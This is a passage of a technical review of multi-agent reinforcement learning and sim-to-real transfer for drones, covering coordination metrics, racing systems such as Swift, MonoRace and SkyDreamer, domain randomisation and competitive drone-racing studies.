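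Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent chose an action and the combination set both rewards. The rewards changed every round, and the agents could exchange a symbol before acting. To measure signalling, they calculated how much an agent's message $m$ reveals about its own next action $a$:

$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

$p(a,m)$ is the share of rounds in which action $a$ and message $m$ occur together. The result is zero if the message carries no information about the action. In games with two actions it was 0.202, and one agent's symbols visibly matched what it did next, so the agents seemed to be announcing their plans.

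The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived. The messages could no longer have any effect, yet the score was 0.198, practically the same. This happened because one set of layers in the network fed both the action and the message, so inputs that led to different actions also tended to produce different messages. With separate networks for actions and messages, the score dropped to 0.028.

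To test whether receivers listened to messages, Lowe and colleagues held a game fixed, changed only the message and recalculated how likely the receiver was to take each action. The change made almost no difference in 89% of the games with two actions and 99.9% of the games with eight. The comparison has to be made within one game because the rewards can make the first action the best reply to a message in one game and the second action the best reply in another. Even if a receiver always acted on honest messages, its actions would then look unrelated to them when averaged over many games.

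If agents trained with a communication channel earn more reward than agents trained without one, that is good evidence that they communicate, though agents may also communicate without earning more. Switching the channel off after training is a less reliable test, because a neural network can fail on any input it has never seen, including a silent channel, even if the messages never carried useful information.

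The same approach works for agents without a radio. A drone's position and movement can act as a signal to the drone behind it. To test whether the follower responds, a researcher can change the leader's position in the follower's observations and leave everything else unchanged. Gleave and colleagues did much the same when they hid the opponent's position from the runner.

### Equal rewards, unequal coordination

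Two studies from 2026 looked for coordination problems that a team's total reward doesn't reveal. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) propose measuring how much agents get in each other's way, whether they complete shared tasks, how they divide the work, and how much time they waste. In STAT, their main test world, agents choose tasks scattered across a grid. If several choose the same task, the nearest one gets it and the others stand idle for a step.

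Cardei and colleagues compared the average results of learning methods in pairs. In 121 of 276 comparisons, the two methods' rewards differed by no more than 1%. In 31 of those 121, one method caused at least twice as many clashes over tasks as the other, and in 38, one caused at least twice as much forced idling. They then retrained three methods with a penalty for clashing. Clashes fell by 22%, 12% and 4%, while the reward for the tasks themselves changed by less than 0.4%.

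Clashes arguably hardly matter in STAT, since losing a step has so little effect, but the same may not be true of real machines. Two drones that choose the same target could collide, and the method with half as many clashes would then be much better.

A low number of clashes can also be misleading. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, the rate of blocked movements was 0.0016 with one method and 0.0227 with another. The first method's rate was lower largely because its robots weren't doing much. They made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, compared with 2.7 for the second method's robots.

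Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to find the starting positions from which a team will do badly. Their method compares how much reward the agents expect. If $Q_i^{\max}(s)$ is the total future reward that agent $i$ predicts for its best action in state $s$, the disagreement is

$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j}\left|Q_i^{\max}(s) - Q_j^{\max}(s)\right|.$$

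If one agent predicts a reward of 100 and its teammate predicts 20, their disagreement $D$ is 80. They share the reward, so at least one prediction must be wrong. The researchers ran only episodes whose starting disagreement exceeded a threshold, set so that about one start in ten would pass.

An episode counted as a failure if its reward was as low as the worst 5% of episodes in random testing. In one task, a speaker that can't move has to tell a listener which landmark to visit. With separately trained agents, filtering random starts by disagreement raised the failure rate from 5% to 11.4%. A genetic search, which repeatedly alters the starts that went worst, raised it to 10.8% alone and 22.7% with the filter.

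The filter made no useful difference in a zombie-fighting game, where 63 to 85% of failures involved no large disagreement at any step. For some partly trained teams, it found fewer failures than random testing did. It also requires each agent to estimate the value of each of its actions, which many reinforcement learning methods don't do.

Despite the study's title, a low reward doesn't establish that coordination failed, because one agent may just have played badly. Gross and colleagues acknowledge this, and they checked how often failures involved a visible coordination problem. In a task where two agents must cover two landmarks, separately trained agents collided in 47.6% of failed episodes and 21.7% of other episodes. For agents that shared a network, the figures were 22.1% and 15.9%, so almost four in five of their failures involved no collision. The method is useful for finding bad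 episodes, but someone still has to investigate what caused them.

### A short procedure

Suppose a team wants to report that two simulated drones learned to hunt a third together. It could first write down what result would count against the claim, then proceed as follows.

1. **Random baseline.** Check that the trained drones beat random ones against the same opponents. Then run the trained pair, each trained drone with a random partner, and two random drones, all against the same frozen prey, and calculate $G$.
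2. **Direct measures.** Record at least two signs of the claimed teamwork, such as flanking and dividing the approach routes, along with near-collisions and time spent idle. Compare them with the random drones. To check whether one hunter responds to the other, change only its partner's position in its observations.
3. **Partner swap.** Pair hunters from every seed with hunters from every other seed and report each result. Train a new prey against the frozen hunters to look for an easy escape.
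4. **Coverage.** Count how much of the possible range of positions and speeds the drones met in training. Positions are continuous, so this means dividing the arena into cells and the speeds into bands. A manoeuvre from a rarely visited part of that range may be little more than a default.
5. **Matched implementations.** When comparing two training methods, use the same network size, starting values, tie rule and amount of training wherever the methods allow it. If a difference between the programs has to stay, run one method both ways and see whether the winner changes.

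## Moving a learned flight policy to a real drone

A drone has to fly reliably before it can block a rival or hunt with a partner. Engineers have learned how to move a flight policy from the simulator to a real drone mainly by racing single drones through gates. The steps below are in the order a team would normally take them, and each deals with a different mismatch between the simulated drone and the real one.

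### Choosing what the policy controls

A quadrotor policy outputs four numbers, and the team first has to decide what they control. They can set the total thrust and three rates of turn, as on the Zurich racing drones. A conventional onboard controller then measures the actual rates with a gyroscope and adjusts the motors until they match the requested rates. The four numbers can also control the four motors directly.

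The conventional controller compensates for some of the simulator's errors. If one propeller is weaker than its simulated counterpart, the drone begins to tip, the controller speeds up that motor, and the policy's commands hardly have to change. But the simulator then has to include the controller. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes such a simulator for Swift, the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots. The simulator reproduced the controller's quirks, such as the way it scales down all four motor signals when the motors reach their limit, and predicted the motor commands with an error below 1%.

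Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology send the policy's commands straight to the motors. In *MonoRace*, they argue that a conventional controller becomes unpredictable when the motors are close to their limits, as they often are in racing. The controller's limit on turn rates also makes laps slower. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated the fastest possible lap of a figure-eight for an ideal drone without delays. It took 2.24 seconds with commands for thrust and turn rates of up to 6 radians (344 degrees) per second, and 2.02 seconds with direct control of the motors.

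A policy that controls the motors directly can damage them. An early Delft policy switched the motors almost exclusively between their lowest and highest settings, and the motors overheated. The simulation didn't model motor temperature, so the switching didn't reduce the policy's reward there. The team then added a penalty for large changes in the commands.

### Measuring the drone

The next step is to find the values for the quadrotor equations. If the simulated thrust is too high, the real drone drifts wide in turns and sinks when it should hold its height. If the simulated inertia is wrong, the drone rotates too far or not far enough.

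*E2E-Fly*, a training and deployment system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, includes a typical procedure for measuring a drone's physical properties. The engineers weigh the drone and measure its arms. They calculate its inertia from a computer model in which every part has the right material and weight, and estimate the error at no more than 10%. They mount a motor and propeller on a test stand, raise the throttle in steps from 0 to 100%, and fit a curve that relates thrust to propeller speed. They also switch the throttle between 5% and 95% and time the response. Their motors had a time constant of 35 milliseconds, close to the Zurich drone's 33 milliseconds.

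Teams can also take the values from flight data. Bahnam and colleagues fitted most of theirs to recordings of fast flights. To measure the gyroscopic effect of the drone's uneven weight distribution, they removed the propellers and threw the drone spinning into the air. Almost nothing else changes the spin of a drone in free fall without propellers.

Kaufmann and colleagues also modelled how the battery's voltage drops under load, which few developers do.

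### Delay

A policy trained on up-to-date information will over-correct when the information is delayed. It responds to a tilt the drone no longer has, pushes the drone too far the other way, and then has to correct that. *E2E-Fly* reports that unmodelled delay often causes rapid oscillations or even a complete loss of control.

The engineers measured a delay of about 90 milliseconds when a computer on the ground flew the drone by radio, and less than 30 with the computer on board. A drone turning at 6 radians per second rotates by 31 degrees in 90 milliseconds and by 10 degrees in 30. To reproduce the delay in simulation, the engineers commanded a sudden change in turn rate on the real drone and recorded the response. They gave the simulated drone the same command, then adjusted its delay and its controller until its response matched. The simulator ran at 30 steps per second, and after these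 adjustments it applied each action three steps late for the radio version and two steps late for the onboard version.

A drone that finds its position with a camera has another delay, because each image takes time to process. Bahnam and colleagues corrected for this outside the policy, using software that calculates where the drone was when the camera took the picture, then uses motion sensor readings since then to estimate where it is now. In a simulation with a camera delay of 17 milliseconds, this reduced the position error from 29 to 10 centimetres.

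### Training on many slightly different drones

Measurement always leaves some error, and a drone also changes afterwards as its battery drains and its parts wear out. Domain randomisation prepares a policy for such differences by giving it a slightly different simulated drone in every training episode. Let $\xi$ be the list of physical values that define one simulated drone, such as its mass, thrust and motor lag, and let $J_\xi(\pi)$ be the expected sum of rewards for policy $\pi$ on that drone. Training then looks for

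$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big],$$

where $p$ is the distribution from which the program draws $\xi$. Ordinary training in a fixed simulator is the special case in which $p$ contains only one drone.

The drawback is that a policy that is safe on every drone in the distribution may be slow on the one its owner has. Suppose a drone has to fly a level bend of radius $r$. If $T$ is its full thrust divided by its mass and $g$ is gravity, part of the thrust holds the drone up and the rest pulls it round the bend, so its highest possible speed, ignoring drag, is

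$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{r\,\sqrt{T^2 - g^2}}.$$

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured a small racing drone with 3-inch propellers. Their values give a $T$ of about 57 metres per second squared, nearly six times gravity. The drone could fly around a bend with a radius of 2 metres at 10.6 metres per second.

Suppose the thrust varies evenly between 70% and 130% of that value during training, and the policy can't tell how much thrust its drone has. The bottom of the range is equivalent to making the drone 43% heavier. The policy scores one point for each metre per second of speed if it gets round the bend, and loses ten points if it crashes.

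| Speed in the bend | Drones that get round | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8 m/s | 100% | 8.8 |
| 9.5 m/s | 83% | 6.2 |
| 10.1 m/s | 67% | 3.4 |
| 10.6 m/s | 50% | 0.3 |

The best policy flies at 8.8 metres per second, the top speed of the weakest drone. Even with no penalty for crashes, flying at 9.5 metres per second would average only 7.9 points. At 8.8 metres per second, a drone with exactly the measured thrust flies 17% slower than it could. Narrowing the thrust range to plus or minus 10% would reduce that loss to 5%, but training would no longer cover a drone with 85% of the measured thrust.

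Ferede and colleagues measured this trade-off on two real drones, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch propellers. They trained a network for each drone with every physical value varied by 0, 10, 20 or 30%. They also trained a general network on ranges wide enough to include both drones. All the networks sent commands directly to the motors, and a motion capture system supplied the drone's position. Each network flew three 12-second flights round a figure-eight of seven gates, with the battery full for the first flight and nearly empty by the third. The table shows average speeds in metres per second.

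| Randomisation | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8 | failed after 5–7 gates | 11.3 | failed after 8–13 gates |
| 10% | 8.5 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 8.7 |
| 20% | 7.6 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 8.1 |
| 30% | 6.9 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| General network | 8.6 | 6.4 | 9.1 | 7.8 |

The networks trained without randomisation were the fastest in simulation and the only ones that failed in real flight. Raising randomisation from 10% to 30% reduced real speed by about a tenth on the small drone and a fifth on the large one. The general network flew both drones, and on the large one it was faster than the specialised network trained with 30% randomisation. In simulation, the specialised networks crashed in nearly every episode on the drone they weren't trained for. Each setting was tested with one network and three flights, so small differences could be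 due to chance, but the networks trained without randomisation failed in all six of their flights.

Randomising the drone's physical values isn't always necessary. Kaufmann and colleagues didn't randomise them for Swift, and *E2E-Fly* randomised only things like starting positions and gates because its developers trusted their measurements. Both policies commanded thrust and turn rates, so a conventional controller could correct some of the remaining errors. Ferede and colleagues had no such controller, which may explain why their networks needed the randomisation.

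### Sensor errors

Motion capture measures a drone's position almost exactly. With that measurement, policies from *E2E-Fly* for hovering, landing, following a path and racing transferred to a real drone after training without simulated sensor noise. *E2E-Fly* found that training without noise wasn't enough for tasks that rely on a camera, so it added random errors to the simulated depth images.

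A policy that relies on camera images also has to work in scenes that look different from its training images. *Deep Drone Racing* (2019) varied the lighting, viewpoint, background and appearance of the gates in simulation. On real tracks, a policy trained this way performed about as well as one trained on real images.

A simulator that leaves out estimation errors may predict lap times well but crash rates poorly. Bahnam and colleagues gave their racing policy its exact position during training, but in flight it had to rely on estimates from one camera and motion sensors. Real lap times closely matched the simulated average. The simulated crash rate was less accurate because wrong position estimates caused some of the real crashes.

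Fast flight can also push a sensor past its limits. The Delft drones accelerated at up to 7 g, and vibration pushed the readings past the accelerometer's 16 g limit. The readings became erratic, and the position estimate soon went wrong. The team then compared each reading with the acceleration their drone model predicted, and used the prediction whenever the two differed by more than 22 metres per second squared. One policy crashed in two of four flights before this change and in none of three after it. Seven flights are too few to prove much, but a crash recording gives stronger evidence. The corrected estimate showed the drone heading into the gate it hit, while the original estimate had lost track of the drone. Ferede and colleagues had the same problem and reduced the vibration by mounting the flight controller on soft gel pads.

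### The first flights

The first flights can use a real drone with simulated obstacles. In *E2E-Fly*, a motion capture system tracks the drone in an empty room, and a computer renders what its camera would see if the room contained obstacles. The policy has to deal with real motors and real air, but flying into a simulated wall does no damage. The software uses conventional control to take off and hover before the policy takes over, and returns to hovering if the drone strays. The developers also built a $280 version of the drone that keeps the expensive computer on the ground.

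### Swift and corrections from real flights

Some errors remain after all this because nobody has an equation for them. Kaufmann and colleagues let the drone's own flights supply the missing part. They trained a first policy in simulation for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes, and then made three flights with it on the real track, about 50 seconds of flying in total. Motion capture guided these flights, while the drone also recorded the position that its own camera and motion sensors would have given it. The researchers could then calculate how far its estimates were from its true position, and how far its acceleration differed from the simulator's prediction:

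$$a_{\text{correction}} = a_{\text{measured}} - a_{\text{simulated}}.$$

The acceleration errors were largely the same whenever the drone was in a similar state, so the simulator could correct for them using the five most similar recorded moments. The position errors varied from flight to flight, so a statistical model generated a new but plausible pattern of drift for each simulated flight. The policy trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. A second round of flights and corrections made almost no difference.

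Kaufmann and colleagues tested Swift in simulators with realistic air forces, realistic position errors or both, and it completed the course each time. A policy trained without corrections, one trained with domain randomisation, and a conventional controller following a precomputed path all failed to finish a single lap. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair, since only Swift had learned from real data. The other methods did better when given the same model of position errors, but only Swift finished reliably.

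Swift then raced three human champions on a 75-metre track with seven gates. Each race was three laps, and the pilots had a week to practise. Swift beat Alex Vanover in 5 of 9 races, Thomas Bitmatta in 4 of 7 and Marvin Schaepper in 6 of 9, and its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human time. It had no motion capture during the races. It had a motion sensor, while the pilots couldn't feel their drones move, and it reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot. But its camera took only 30 images a second, compared with 120 for theirs.

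The corrections were specific to that drone, that track and those conditions. For example, a change in lighting could make the gate detector fail.

### MonoRace in Abu Dhabi

On 11 and 12 April 2025, drones raced in a hall in Abu Dhabi under rules that prevented teams from using Swift's method. The organisers supplied the drones, each with a single camera and motion sensors. They allowed no motion capture, even for preparation, and didn't let the teams measure the track precisely. The track had 11 gates, and a race was two laps.

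The Delft team's entry, MonoRace, won the time trial and then a knockout tournament in which it faced three human world champions. Its policy was a small network with three layers of 64 units. It ran on the flight controller and set the motors 500 times a second. Bahnam and colleagues trained the policy in simulation, with a reward based mainly on progress towards the next gate, and it flew the real drone without further training.

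The team randomised most physical values by 40 or 50% when training most of its policies, which it named after their best real-world times in seconds. For the fastest, M16, it varied thrust and the motors' top speed by only 15%, as one would expect from the example of the bend. The most reliable policy, M23, completed about 88% of 43 flights but took some 7 seconds longer than M16. Randomisation explains only part of that difference, because M23 also earned no extra reward for flying faster than 10 metres per second.

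Without motion capture, the team used the gates to correct its estimate of the camera's angle. The camera sat on a flexible mount, and its angle shifted whenever the drone crashed or was repaired. After each repair, the drone flew the track with one of the safer policies. A program then compared the gates' positions in the recorded images with those predicted from the map and the drone's estimated position, and adjusted the assumed camera angle until the two matched as closely as possible. In tests with deliberate errors of about two degrees, this method recovered the angle to within about one degree.

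MonoRace finished its first two knockout races in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds. The fastest human time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds. The published results include no times for its three opponents, or for MonoRace in the final, so its recorded times are better evidence of its speed than its victories are. MonoRace reached 28.2 metres per second (102 kilometres per hour). At the same event, a system described in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) reached 43 kilometres per hour in the time trial. That system divides the task among separate planning and control modules.

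### SkyDreamer and flight from camera images

MonoRace calculates the drone's position from the corners of the gates and passes the result to the policy. Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025), in *SkyDreamer*, removed that calculation and trained a policy that turns camera images into motor commands on the same model of drone. One network first reduces each image to a 64-by-64 mask that marks where the gates are. The rest of the system receives this mask, the gyroscope readings, the propeller speeds and the positions of the next gates.

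The system is built around a world model, a network with a memory that learns to predict what will happen next. During training, the network also learned to estimate the drone's true position, thrust and camera angle, using correct values from the simulator. The policy learned from short sequences generated by the world model, each less than a fifth of a second long.

Simulated masks were much cleaner than real ones, so the researchers trained another network on about 4,000 real and simulated masks to make the simulated ones look real. They also simulated 33 milliseconds of camera delay and 11 milliseconds of action delay.

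SkyDreamer flew 75 laps on three small tracks without a crash, at up to 13 metres per second, not counting a flight that the team aborted because the software missed a gate the drone had passed. On one track, the researchers had to cover part of the room that the first network kept mistaking for a gate. A retrained version flew a larger track at up to 21 metres per second and completed five of six flights, though the drone touched a gate once or twice in three of those five. The sixth flight, with a different drone, ended in a crash. The researchers think the likely cause was that drone's camera angle, which was outside the range covered in training.

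SkyDreamer also turned its camera towards the gates, although no reward term covered where the camera pointed. The behaviour was therefore emergent, and it appeared on a real drone. *Dream to Fly* (Romero, Shenai and colleagues, 2025) reported the same behaviour in a policy that learned from pixels. Swift and MonoRace needed an explicit reward or penalty to keep the gates in view. SkyDreamer had to see the gates to find its way through them, whereas MonoRace's policy always received its exact position in training, so seeing the gates did not help it fly.

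### Adapting while flying

The policy in the example of the bend flew slowly because it had no way to identify which drone it was flying. SkyDreamer partly solves this problem with a world model that estimates the drone's thrust and the top speed of its motors within about a second of take-off, so the policy can adjust to them. On one flight with a failing battery, the motors' top speed fell from 3,200 to 2,200 radians per second. In training, the top speed had never been below 2,480 and had stayed constant during each flight. The estimate still followed the drop, and the drone took a different path and completed all five laps.

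Ferede and colleagues had tried something similar with less success. They gave their general network its recent actions, its recent states or even the drone's true physical values, and none of these clearly improved its training. They suspected the network might need longer training or different settings. SkyDreamer differs from their network in its memory, learning algorithm and training targets, so it is hard to say which of these made it more successful.

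SkyDreamer's network stays the same during a flight, but Ren and colleagues kept training their policy with data from the real drone. They began with a cautious policy trained on a simple model, without measuring the drone precisely. As the drone flew, a second network learned the difference between the model's predictions and the drone's actual motion. The policy then trained in the corrected simulator, in short runs that began from states the real drone had just been in, so that prediction errors had little time to build up. Each update took about nine seconds.

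The drone's path was fixed, but the system also decided how fast to fly it. It allowed less time for the path as long as the drone's predicted distance from it stayed within a safety limit, and more time if the error grew. In about 100 seconds of flight, the top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second on a straight course flown back and forth, and from 2.2 to 7.2 on a figure-eight.

The researchers then added 60 grams to the 192-gram drone, clipped the tips of its propellers, or did both. The drone strayed badly from its path at first, but a single update removed most of the error. It settled at a lower top speed than the unmodified drone, as it should have. In an inspection task with a fan blowing across the route, its time fell from 12 to 7 seconds.

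These methods use the distribution $p$ differently. System identification looks for the one $\xi$ that matches the real drone, and works as long as the drone doesn't change. Randomisation lets a policy fly a range of drones, but makes it fly more slowly. Learned corrections can capture effects that no value of $\xi$ describes, but only in conditions like those of the recorded flights. Adaptation can adjust to a drone as it changes, so the policy doesn't have to fly every drone as if it were the weakest one. Ren and colleagues' version needs the most equipment, because it depends on motion capture and a powerful graphics card on the ground, whereas SkyDreamer runs entirely on board the drone. The teams flew different drones on different courses, so their results don't show which method is best.

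### What single-drone flights leave untested

Policies trained in simulation can now fly a real drone through gates at least as fast as champion pilots, and SkyDreamer's 75 laps show they can do so consistently. But all three racing systems had a map of the gates, the flights took place in prepared indoor spaces, and nobody tested whether the policies could fly a new track without retraining.

None of the three could detect an opponent. Swift lost ten of its races against the champions, four of them because it collided with the other drone. It also couldn't detect whether it was ahead, so it took the same risks when leading as when trailing. MonoRace came third in a race between four autonomous drones. It took off first, caught up with the slower drones and flew into one of them.

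## Strategies between agents that have been tried on hardware

Two later studies gave racing drones the positions of their rivals, which Swift and MonoRace lacked. The drones trained against one another in simulation and then raced in real halls with motion capture. Other teams have tested cooperating drones, ground vehicles and small soccer robots at lower speeds.

### A reward for being first

Pasumarti and colleagues wanted to know whether drones would learn fast flight and racing tactics from a reward for being ahead, with no term for speed. They trained two drones against each other with these rewards and penalties:

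- 10 points for passing a gate while leading, or 5 while trailing;
- 50 points for completing a lap in the lead;
- a penalty for commanding fast rotation;
- a penalty of 2 for a crash that ends the flight, or 0.1 for a lighter contact.

Both of their tracks have six gate passages per lap, so a drone that leads for a whole lap earns 6 × 10 + 50 = 110 points, and one that trails for a whole lap earns 30. The trailing drone earns points at the gates even though the researchers' introduction describes the reward as given only for finishing a lap before the opponent. It can learn to fly the course from those 30 points without ever winning, while the other 80 depend on competition. The reward is also less sparse than it sounds, because a lap takes about five seconds and a drone passes a gate roughly every 0.8 seconds.

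The team trained four kinds of policy to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of training with a rival. Two had the sparse reward, and of these one trained alone (the sparse solo policy) and one with a rival (the sparse competitive policy). The other two, one trained alone and one with a rival, had a dense reward for each metre of progress towards the next gate. The dense competitive policy also earned points for gaining ground on its rival.

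The solo policies first flew alone in simulation, with 50 three-lap runs on each track. The table gives the average lap time and the share of runs completed.

| Track | Dense solo policy | Sparse solo policy |
|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 4.76 s, 100% | 5.29 s, 100% |
| Figure-eight with obstacles | no laps, 0% | 5.72 s, 98% |
| Complex | 5.68 s, 98% | 6.42 s, 94% |
| Complex with obstacles | no laps, 0% | 10.08 s, 0% |

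On clear tracks, the dense reward produced faster drones. A drone that trains alone on the sparse reward gets the same points for a gate whether it arrives early or late, so only the discount factor favours speed. With a rival on the track, a drone that arrives second gets half the points for the gate and may miss the 50-point bonus.

The obstacles forced drones to move away from the next gate before they could reach it. The progress reward subtracts a point for each metre a drone moves away from the gate. A drone that completes the detour earns those points back, so it loses little overall, but a drone early in training seldom completes the detour and mostly just loses points. Pasumarti and colleagues argue that the progress reward restricts what drones try during training, which fits this explanation.

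### Winning in simulation and in the hall

Every policy then raced every other in simulation, 50 times on each version of each track. The sparse competitive policy won 91% of its races on average. On the clear tracks, it beat the dense solo policy in all 50 races on the figure-eight and in 42 of 50 on the complex track. Its lowest win rates were 62% against the sparse solo policy and 66% against the dense competitive one, both on the clear figure-eight. The researchers attribute these low rates mainly to opponents that flew into it or behaved erratically in ways it had not met in training.

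The 91% average is inflated, because half of the races were on tracks with obstacles, where most of the opponents couldn't finish. The most informative comparison is with the sparse solo policy, which differs only in having trained alone. Training with a rival brought a fairly modest advantage on the clear figure-eight, but on the complex track with obstacles it seems to be what allowed the policy to finish.

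The real races took place in a hall with 25 motion capture cameras, and the policies had no further training. On the figure-eight, the sparse competitive policy's average speed differed from its simulated speed by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the dense solo policy. The competitive policy also crashed less often and was the only one to complete the figure-eight with obstacles. Both policies used the same simulator, randomisation and hardware. Pasumarti and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that a rival works like extra domain randomisation because it pushes the learner into situations that it would never reach alone.

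Each pairing flew only three real races per track. On the complex track, the sparse competitive policy beat the dense solo policy twice, and the third race was a draw after a collision. The sparse competitive policy also had the better record against the dense solo policy on the figure-eight track, but the two had the same average win rate there.

The dense competitive policy transferred badly to hardware and lost to its other opponents, but all three of its races against the sparse competitive policy were draws, meaning that both drones crashed. The sparse policy's drone crashed twice when it had a clear lead, and once at the start as both drones rushed towards the central gate. In simulation, the sparse policy had won about two thirds of its races against the dense one.

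A drone with a clear lead can still crash because of the drone behind it. Its network receives the rival's position and velocity, and unfamiliar values can lead to a bad action even when the rival is no threat. A bad opponent can therefore be more dangerous to a real drone than a good one. The simulated runner that fell over when its opponent lay in a strange position had the same weakness.

### One illustrated block

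Pasumarti and colleagues support their claim of real-world blocking with one illustrated manoeuvre. A drone with a slight lead took a wide line into a gate and forced its rival to the outside, and the rival hit the frame. For comparison, they show the safer path a drone flew after its opponent had crashed.

The difference between the paths is what one would expect from blocking, but speed might also explain it. The researchers' drone averaged 5.9 metres per second against an active rival and 5.3 against a crashed one. Once the rival is out, the drone is certain to get the full reward for each remaining gate it passes, so it has less reason to take risks. A faster drone needs more room to turn, so it might take the wide line whatever the rival's position.

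The researchers could test this by recording many approaches to the same gate and checking whether the leader moves towards whichever side the rival is on. They could also replay one approach in simulation and change only the rival's position in the leader's observations.

### Four drones and a Swiss champion

Geles and colleagues raced up to four drones at once, sometimes together with Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion who had also raced against Swift. Each race was three laps, or 21 gate passages. The main measure, race completion, gives partial credit for unfinished races, so a drone that crashes at the last gate still scores 95%.

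| Race | Pilot | Flights | Race completion | Best finishing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Drone | 13 | 100% | 16.07 s |
| Alone | Schaepper | 10 | 100% | 17.11 s |
| Two drones | Drones | 6 | 100% | 16.31 s |
| Three drones | Drones | 9 | 100% | 16.17 s |
| Four drones | Drones | 12 | 91% | 16.81 s |
| One drone against Schaepper | Drone | 5 | 100% | 16.28 s |
| One drone against Schaepper | Schaepper | 5 | 53% | 17.09 s |
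| Three drones against Schaepper | Drones | 12 | 92% | 16.64 s |
| Three drones against Schaepper | Schaepper | 4 | 58% | 25.78 s |

Each drone in a race counts as one flight, so the 12 flights against Schaepper come from four races. Schaepper won none of the nine races, but came second in one after two opposing drones collided. A drone touched his in one of the one-against-one races, but none did in the larger races.

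The drones had much better information than Schaepper, who flew by the video from his drone's camera. The motion capture system measured the position and velocity of every drone, including those behind, up to 400 times a second, and a desktop computer ran all the policies. The races therefore compared sensing as well as skill. Geles and colleagues acknowledge that drones relying on cameras would face conditions more like Schaepper's.

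The start also put Schaepper at a disadvantage. The drones started from a hover, whereas he preferred to take off from a stand. When each flew alone, the drone's best race was 1.04 seconds faster than his and its best first lap was 1.09 seconds faster, so practically the whole gap arose on the first lap. Once he was up to speed, his best lap took 5.19 seconds and the drone's took 5.10.

Geles and colleagues observed that Schaepper was usually behind and took growing risks to catch up, often hitting a gate or losing control. He told them that falling behind early forces a pilot to take riskier lines. His low completion rate therefore partly reflects how the races began. The drones don't seem to have taken more risks under pressure, but they were seldom behind him. With only nine races against one pilot, these patterns could be largely due to chance.

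### Which training made drones crash less

The researchers could compare training methods on a much larger scale in simulation. They ran 64,000 four-drone races between policies from five methods:

- Drones that had trained alone were the fastest, at 4.93 seconds a lap, but crashed in most races.
- Drones from a group of four that had trained together averaged 5.02 seconds and collided less, though they coped badly with unfamiliar opponents.
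- Drones that had trained against their own earlier versions averaged 5.06 seconds and completed about 80% of the course.
- Drones that had trained in the league, which also included fixed opponents of other kinds, averaged 4.96 seconds and had the highest completion rate.
- League drones without a special network component for observing rivals crashed into gates more often than into other drones.

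Solo-trained drones still took first place most often, because the ones that survived were so fast. Geles and colleagues accept that a solo-trained policy may be the better choice when only winning matters. Their comparison supports the claim that league training makes drones safer around other drones, but not that it makes them more likely to win.

In a second test, each policy raced copies of itself, and the jointly trained drones fell to about 60% completion. League drones completed about 90% of the course with four in the race, the largest number they had trained with. With eight, they completed 56%, which means the average drone was out before the end of its second lap. Geles and colleagues write that league training maintains competitive performance with eight drones, but this is true only in comparison with the other methods.

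The headline figure of 50% fewer collisions also comes from simulation. Averaged over all race sizes, league drones crashed in 23% of cases and solo-trained drones in 78%. But the solo-trained drones couldn't observe their rivals at all, so the figure mostly measures the value of seeing other drones and learning from encounters with them. Training against earlier versions is a fairer comparison for the league. The two methods did about equally well with four copies in the race, and the league did better with more.

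### How much collision avoidance the reward specified

Geles and colleagues write that their drones learned to avoid collisions without explicit safety constraints, although the reward has a proximity term and a crash penalty. At a distance $d$ of less than 0.2 metres from the nearest rival, the proximity term subtracts

$$r_{\text{prox}} = (\lambda v + 1)\, e^{-7(d - 0.1)/0.1}$$

points per step, where $v$ is its speed and $\lambda$ is the proximity coefficient, which the team set to 0.01. A collision with another drone costs a further $\lambda v + 1$ points, or 1.15 at 15 metres per second.

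In their supplement, the researchers varied $\lambda$ and found that higher values made the drones slower but safer. They chose 0.01 because it kept lap times competitive while the drones completed over 89% of the course. So they at least partly decided how cautious the drones should be. The test doesn't show what the drones would do with no penalty for collisions, because the formula subtracts up to one point even when $\lambda$ is zero.

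They would probably still avoid one another, since a crash usually ends the flight. At 15 metres per second, progress pays about 0.3 points per step. With the discount factor of 0.985, all future progress is worth about

$$\frac{0.3}{1 - 0.985} = 20 \text{ points.}$$

A drone that crashes early in a race loses those 20 points as well as the 1.15. Most of the incentive to avoid a rival therefore comes from the reward for flying the course, which has no term for rivals.

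The reward doesn't specify how a drone should avoid a collision. The proximity penalty starts at such a short distance that two drones closing at 5 metres per second can collide within a single step of reaching that distance. Drones have to learn any earlier reaction, such as giving up a pass or choosing another line, during training.

The evidence for such anticipation comes from the critic, the second network that predicts future reward during training. The researchers took an overtaking manoeuvre from a real race and computed the critic's predictions with the drone placed at other positions. The predictions were low around each rival and along the path it was about to fly. This is good evidence that the critic had learned to anticipate where rivals were heading. But the critic doesn't fly the drone, so the analysis is less direct evidence of what the policy was responding to.

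Geles and colleagues saw several successful overtakes in the real races, but these were infrequent because all the drones flew close to the fastest possible line. They also report that their drones learned to block, but they analyse only an overtake in detail.

### Swarms that fly through each other

Real drones have learned to avoid one another. In *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Batra, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained drones to reach assigned positions in a formation. Each drone observed its own state and its neighbours' relative positions and velocities. In the hardest scenario, two teams swapped places several times, so each team had to fly through the other.

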